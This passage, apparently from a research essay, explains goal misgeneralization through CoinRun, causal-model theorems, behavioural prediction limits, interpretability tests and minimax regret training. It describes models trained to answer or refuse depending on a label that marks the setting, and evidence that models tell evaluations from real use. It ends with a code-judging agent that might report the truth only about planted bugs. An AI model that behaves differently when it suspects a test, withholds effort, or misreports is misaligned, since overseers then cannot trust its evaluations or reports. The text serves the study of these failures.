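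But the theorem takes the goal as given, as Friedl and colleagues note. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any utility defined on the same variables. A model of how walls, enemies and coins work in CoinRun is therefore as useful for going right as for reaching the coin. An agent that went right successfully in every kind of level would have low regret for going right, and the theorem would guarantee that it knows whatever affects its success at going right, which need not include the coin. An agent could have low regret for reaching the coin when the coin moves only if it was already pursuing the coin in those levels.

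The theorem also doesn't apply directly to games like CoinRun, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine its utility. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this assumption.

### What behaviour can reveal

If competence doesn't determine an agent's goal, a developer might try to predict its decisions from its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much can be predicted this way. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. They then ask whether an observer can rule out any decision after a shift.

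In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure level, Z = 1. Among these patients, A always works and B works half the time. The AI then moves to a group of patients whose blood pressure has been set to Z = 1 by a second drug. A looks like the obvious choice, but two internal models fit the training data perfectly and disagree about it:

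| Internal model | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% |
| Second | 40% | 80% |

They can disagree because patients who reach Z = 1 naturally may differ in hidden ways from patients who reach it because of a drug. The observer doesn't know which model guides the AI, so they can't rule out either treatment.

The data do narrow the possibilities. The AI might believe that A is up to 40 percentage points worse than B or up to 80 points better, whereas without data the range would be 100 points each way. If p is the share of training patients with Z = 1, the lowest possible advantage for A is:

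p − p/2 − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

With the same success rates, the observer could therefore rule out B if more than two-thirds of the training patients had Z = 1. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range. However, Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that the mechanism behind Z has changed, not how, no amount of behavioural data from the original setting can rule out any decision.

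These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is maximizing. If the agent has adopted a proxy with an unknown relation to the measured outcome, its behaviour reveals nothing about its choices after the shift. Some knowledge of the relation helps. Suppose at least 90% of recoveries also count as successes by the agent's own standard. The agent could then believe that A is up to 64 points worse than B, compared with up to 40 when the observer knows the goal.

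The calculation also shows why CoinRun is a hard case. If a situation never occurs in training, p is zero and the range is as wide as it would be with no data.

### Looking for the goal inside an agent

Explaining the agent's network might reveal its goal without the missing levels. The CoinRun agent's network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

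They also made gradient heat maps of the critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. An analyst with only these maps could easily have thought that the coin mattered too. As in the hospital-tag experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, a bright area on the map was poor evidence that the object there affected the output.

So the critic seemed to assign high value to reaching the wall. To test whether the actor also had this goal, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases. An accurate explanation of the critic would have given the wrong goal for the actor, and the researchers needed another altered level to show this.

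These tests worked partly because the researchers already suspected that the agent's goal was the wall or the coin. Finding a "coin feature" in the actor wouldn't have settled whether the agent was pursuing the coin, because the actor could encode coins without using that information to choose where to go.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, describe maze agents' goals based on their behaviour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, 96 of them on two goals in sequence, then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted which object the agent would reach first. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of pairs that had not been used to calculate them, so the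 agents had fairly consistent preferences even about objects they had never encountered.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the maze with the yellow gem. The two experiments used different objects and training, so this may mean only that it is hard to predict which feature will matter more. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Looking only at an agent's most recent training could therefore mislead us about its goals. Their method predicts preferences from the whole training sequence and worked on new kinds of sequence, though only in these small mazes.

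### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

A chest-drain detector and an agent that goes right both learn to use a cue that predicts success in training, and both keep using it after that relation changes. But a goal is harder to check than a diagnosis. A CT scan can confirm a pneumothorax, while researchers have to infer an agent's goal from where the coin was and where the agent went, and several goals may fit.

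An agent's actions also affect which situations it meets, whereas the X-ray classifiers in the diagrams had no effect on their patients. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were therefore valuable. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

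In a selection diagram, S would point at episode length. The harmful change, a world without monsters, resulted from the agent's own success. To forecast it, a developer would have to follow the arrows from the agent's actions to later states, which depend on how good the agent becomes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met monster-free situations in training and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Limited experience can also create false patterns. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which narrow exploration reinforced misleading correlations.

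The third difference is that a capable model may recognize the setting and act differently because of it. X-ray networks can recognize a hospital too, but they use this to guess a diagnosis. An agent could use the same kind of information to decide which task to perform, or whether to perform it at all:

S → cues → decision

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that do this. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of 375 multiple-choice questions, then trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite. After training, the model played each character about half the time.

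Next, they used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to play Alice almost every time:

| Label on the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A (used in training) | 40% | 63% |
| B | 40% | 0% |

The questions were identical, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

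More varied training doesn't necessarily solve this. In a version with six labels, the researchers built a model that refused on the other three labels after training on any three. In another version, the labels were years, and after training on tasks from 2025, the model performed poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027.

The researchers deliberately built these failures into the models and don't expect natural ones to look much like them. The experiments show that reward on one set of tasks can select behaviour that is useless on another, but not how often ordinary training does this. A more natural related failure may be emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow topic makes it misaligned in many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it alongside goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization.

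In transportability theory, a model's ability to recognize tests is mainly a problem of missing data, since the network doesn't change between testing and deployment. If every test contains some sign that it is a test, the developer never observes how the model responds to deployment inputs. When the sign is an explicit label, the developer can easily fix this by putting the label B on a test question and observing the response. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial evaluations from real use, and the signs these models rely on may be as hard to remove as the traces of a hospital in an X-ray.

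### Training where the goals differ

Adding levels by hand works only if someone has thought of the right ones. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose having a program search for them. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. In CoinRun, most levels with the coin away from the end would count.

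Ordinary training maximizes average reward, which gives rare levels little weight. If 2% of levels are distinguishing and an agent fails all of them by going right, it still earns 98% of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy if it gets only within ε of the best average reward and no more than a share ε of levels are distinguishing.

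Minimax regret training replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary program chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those:

regret = best possible reward in the level − agent's reward in the level

An agent that always moves right has high regret on levels where it misses a reachable coin, so the adversary should choose those levels until the agent changes. Regret is zero on levels that no agent could solve, so maximizing regret instead of minimizing reward stops the adversary from concentrating on them. An agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels, so it can't badly misgeneralize on them.

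The experiments used three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training supply from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced misgeneralizing agents until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in a corner, ordinary training needed 10%, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% and some succeeded at lower shares. Training with the most flexible adversary, when it was given the exact best reward for each level, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

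The results were less reliable without the exact figures for the best possible reward. An adversary normally has to estimate that reward from the highest reward the agent has achieved. In the most complex game, collecting keys to open chests, the agent rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimates were poor. In that game, the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

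The adversary is also limited to levels it can produce. When the supply contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the program that edits levels could create them. A selection diagram could help by listing the variables that the editor should be able to change. The contest resembles the one in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, except that the diagram and the source data limit the adversary there, while the simulator limits it here.

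Another approach is to let the agent continue learning after deployment. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalized correctly when it trained only with the coin at the right and then kept learning in the test levels without reward information.

Minimax regret also requires a correct reward in the distinguishing levels, which is easy to provide for a coin but not for every task. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that judges whether code is correct, trained on a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the agent might learn to report either whether the code works or what the engineer would think. These goals lead to different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and there the engineer would reward the wrong answer. Developers could plant subtle bugs so that they know the right answers, but an agent that could tell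 planted bugs from natural ones might report the truth only about the planted ones.
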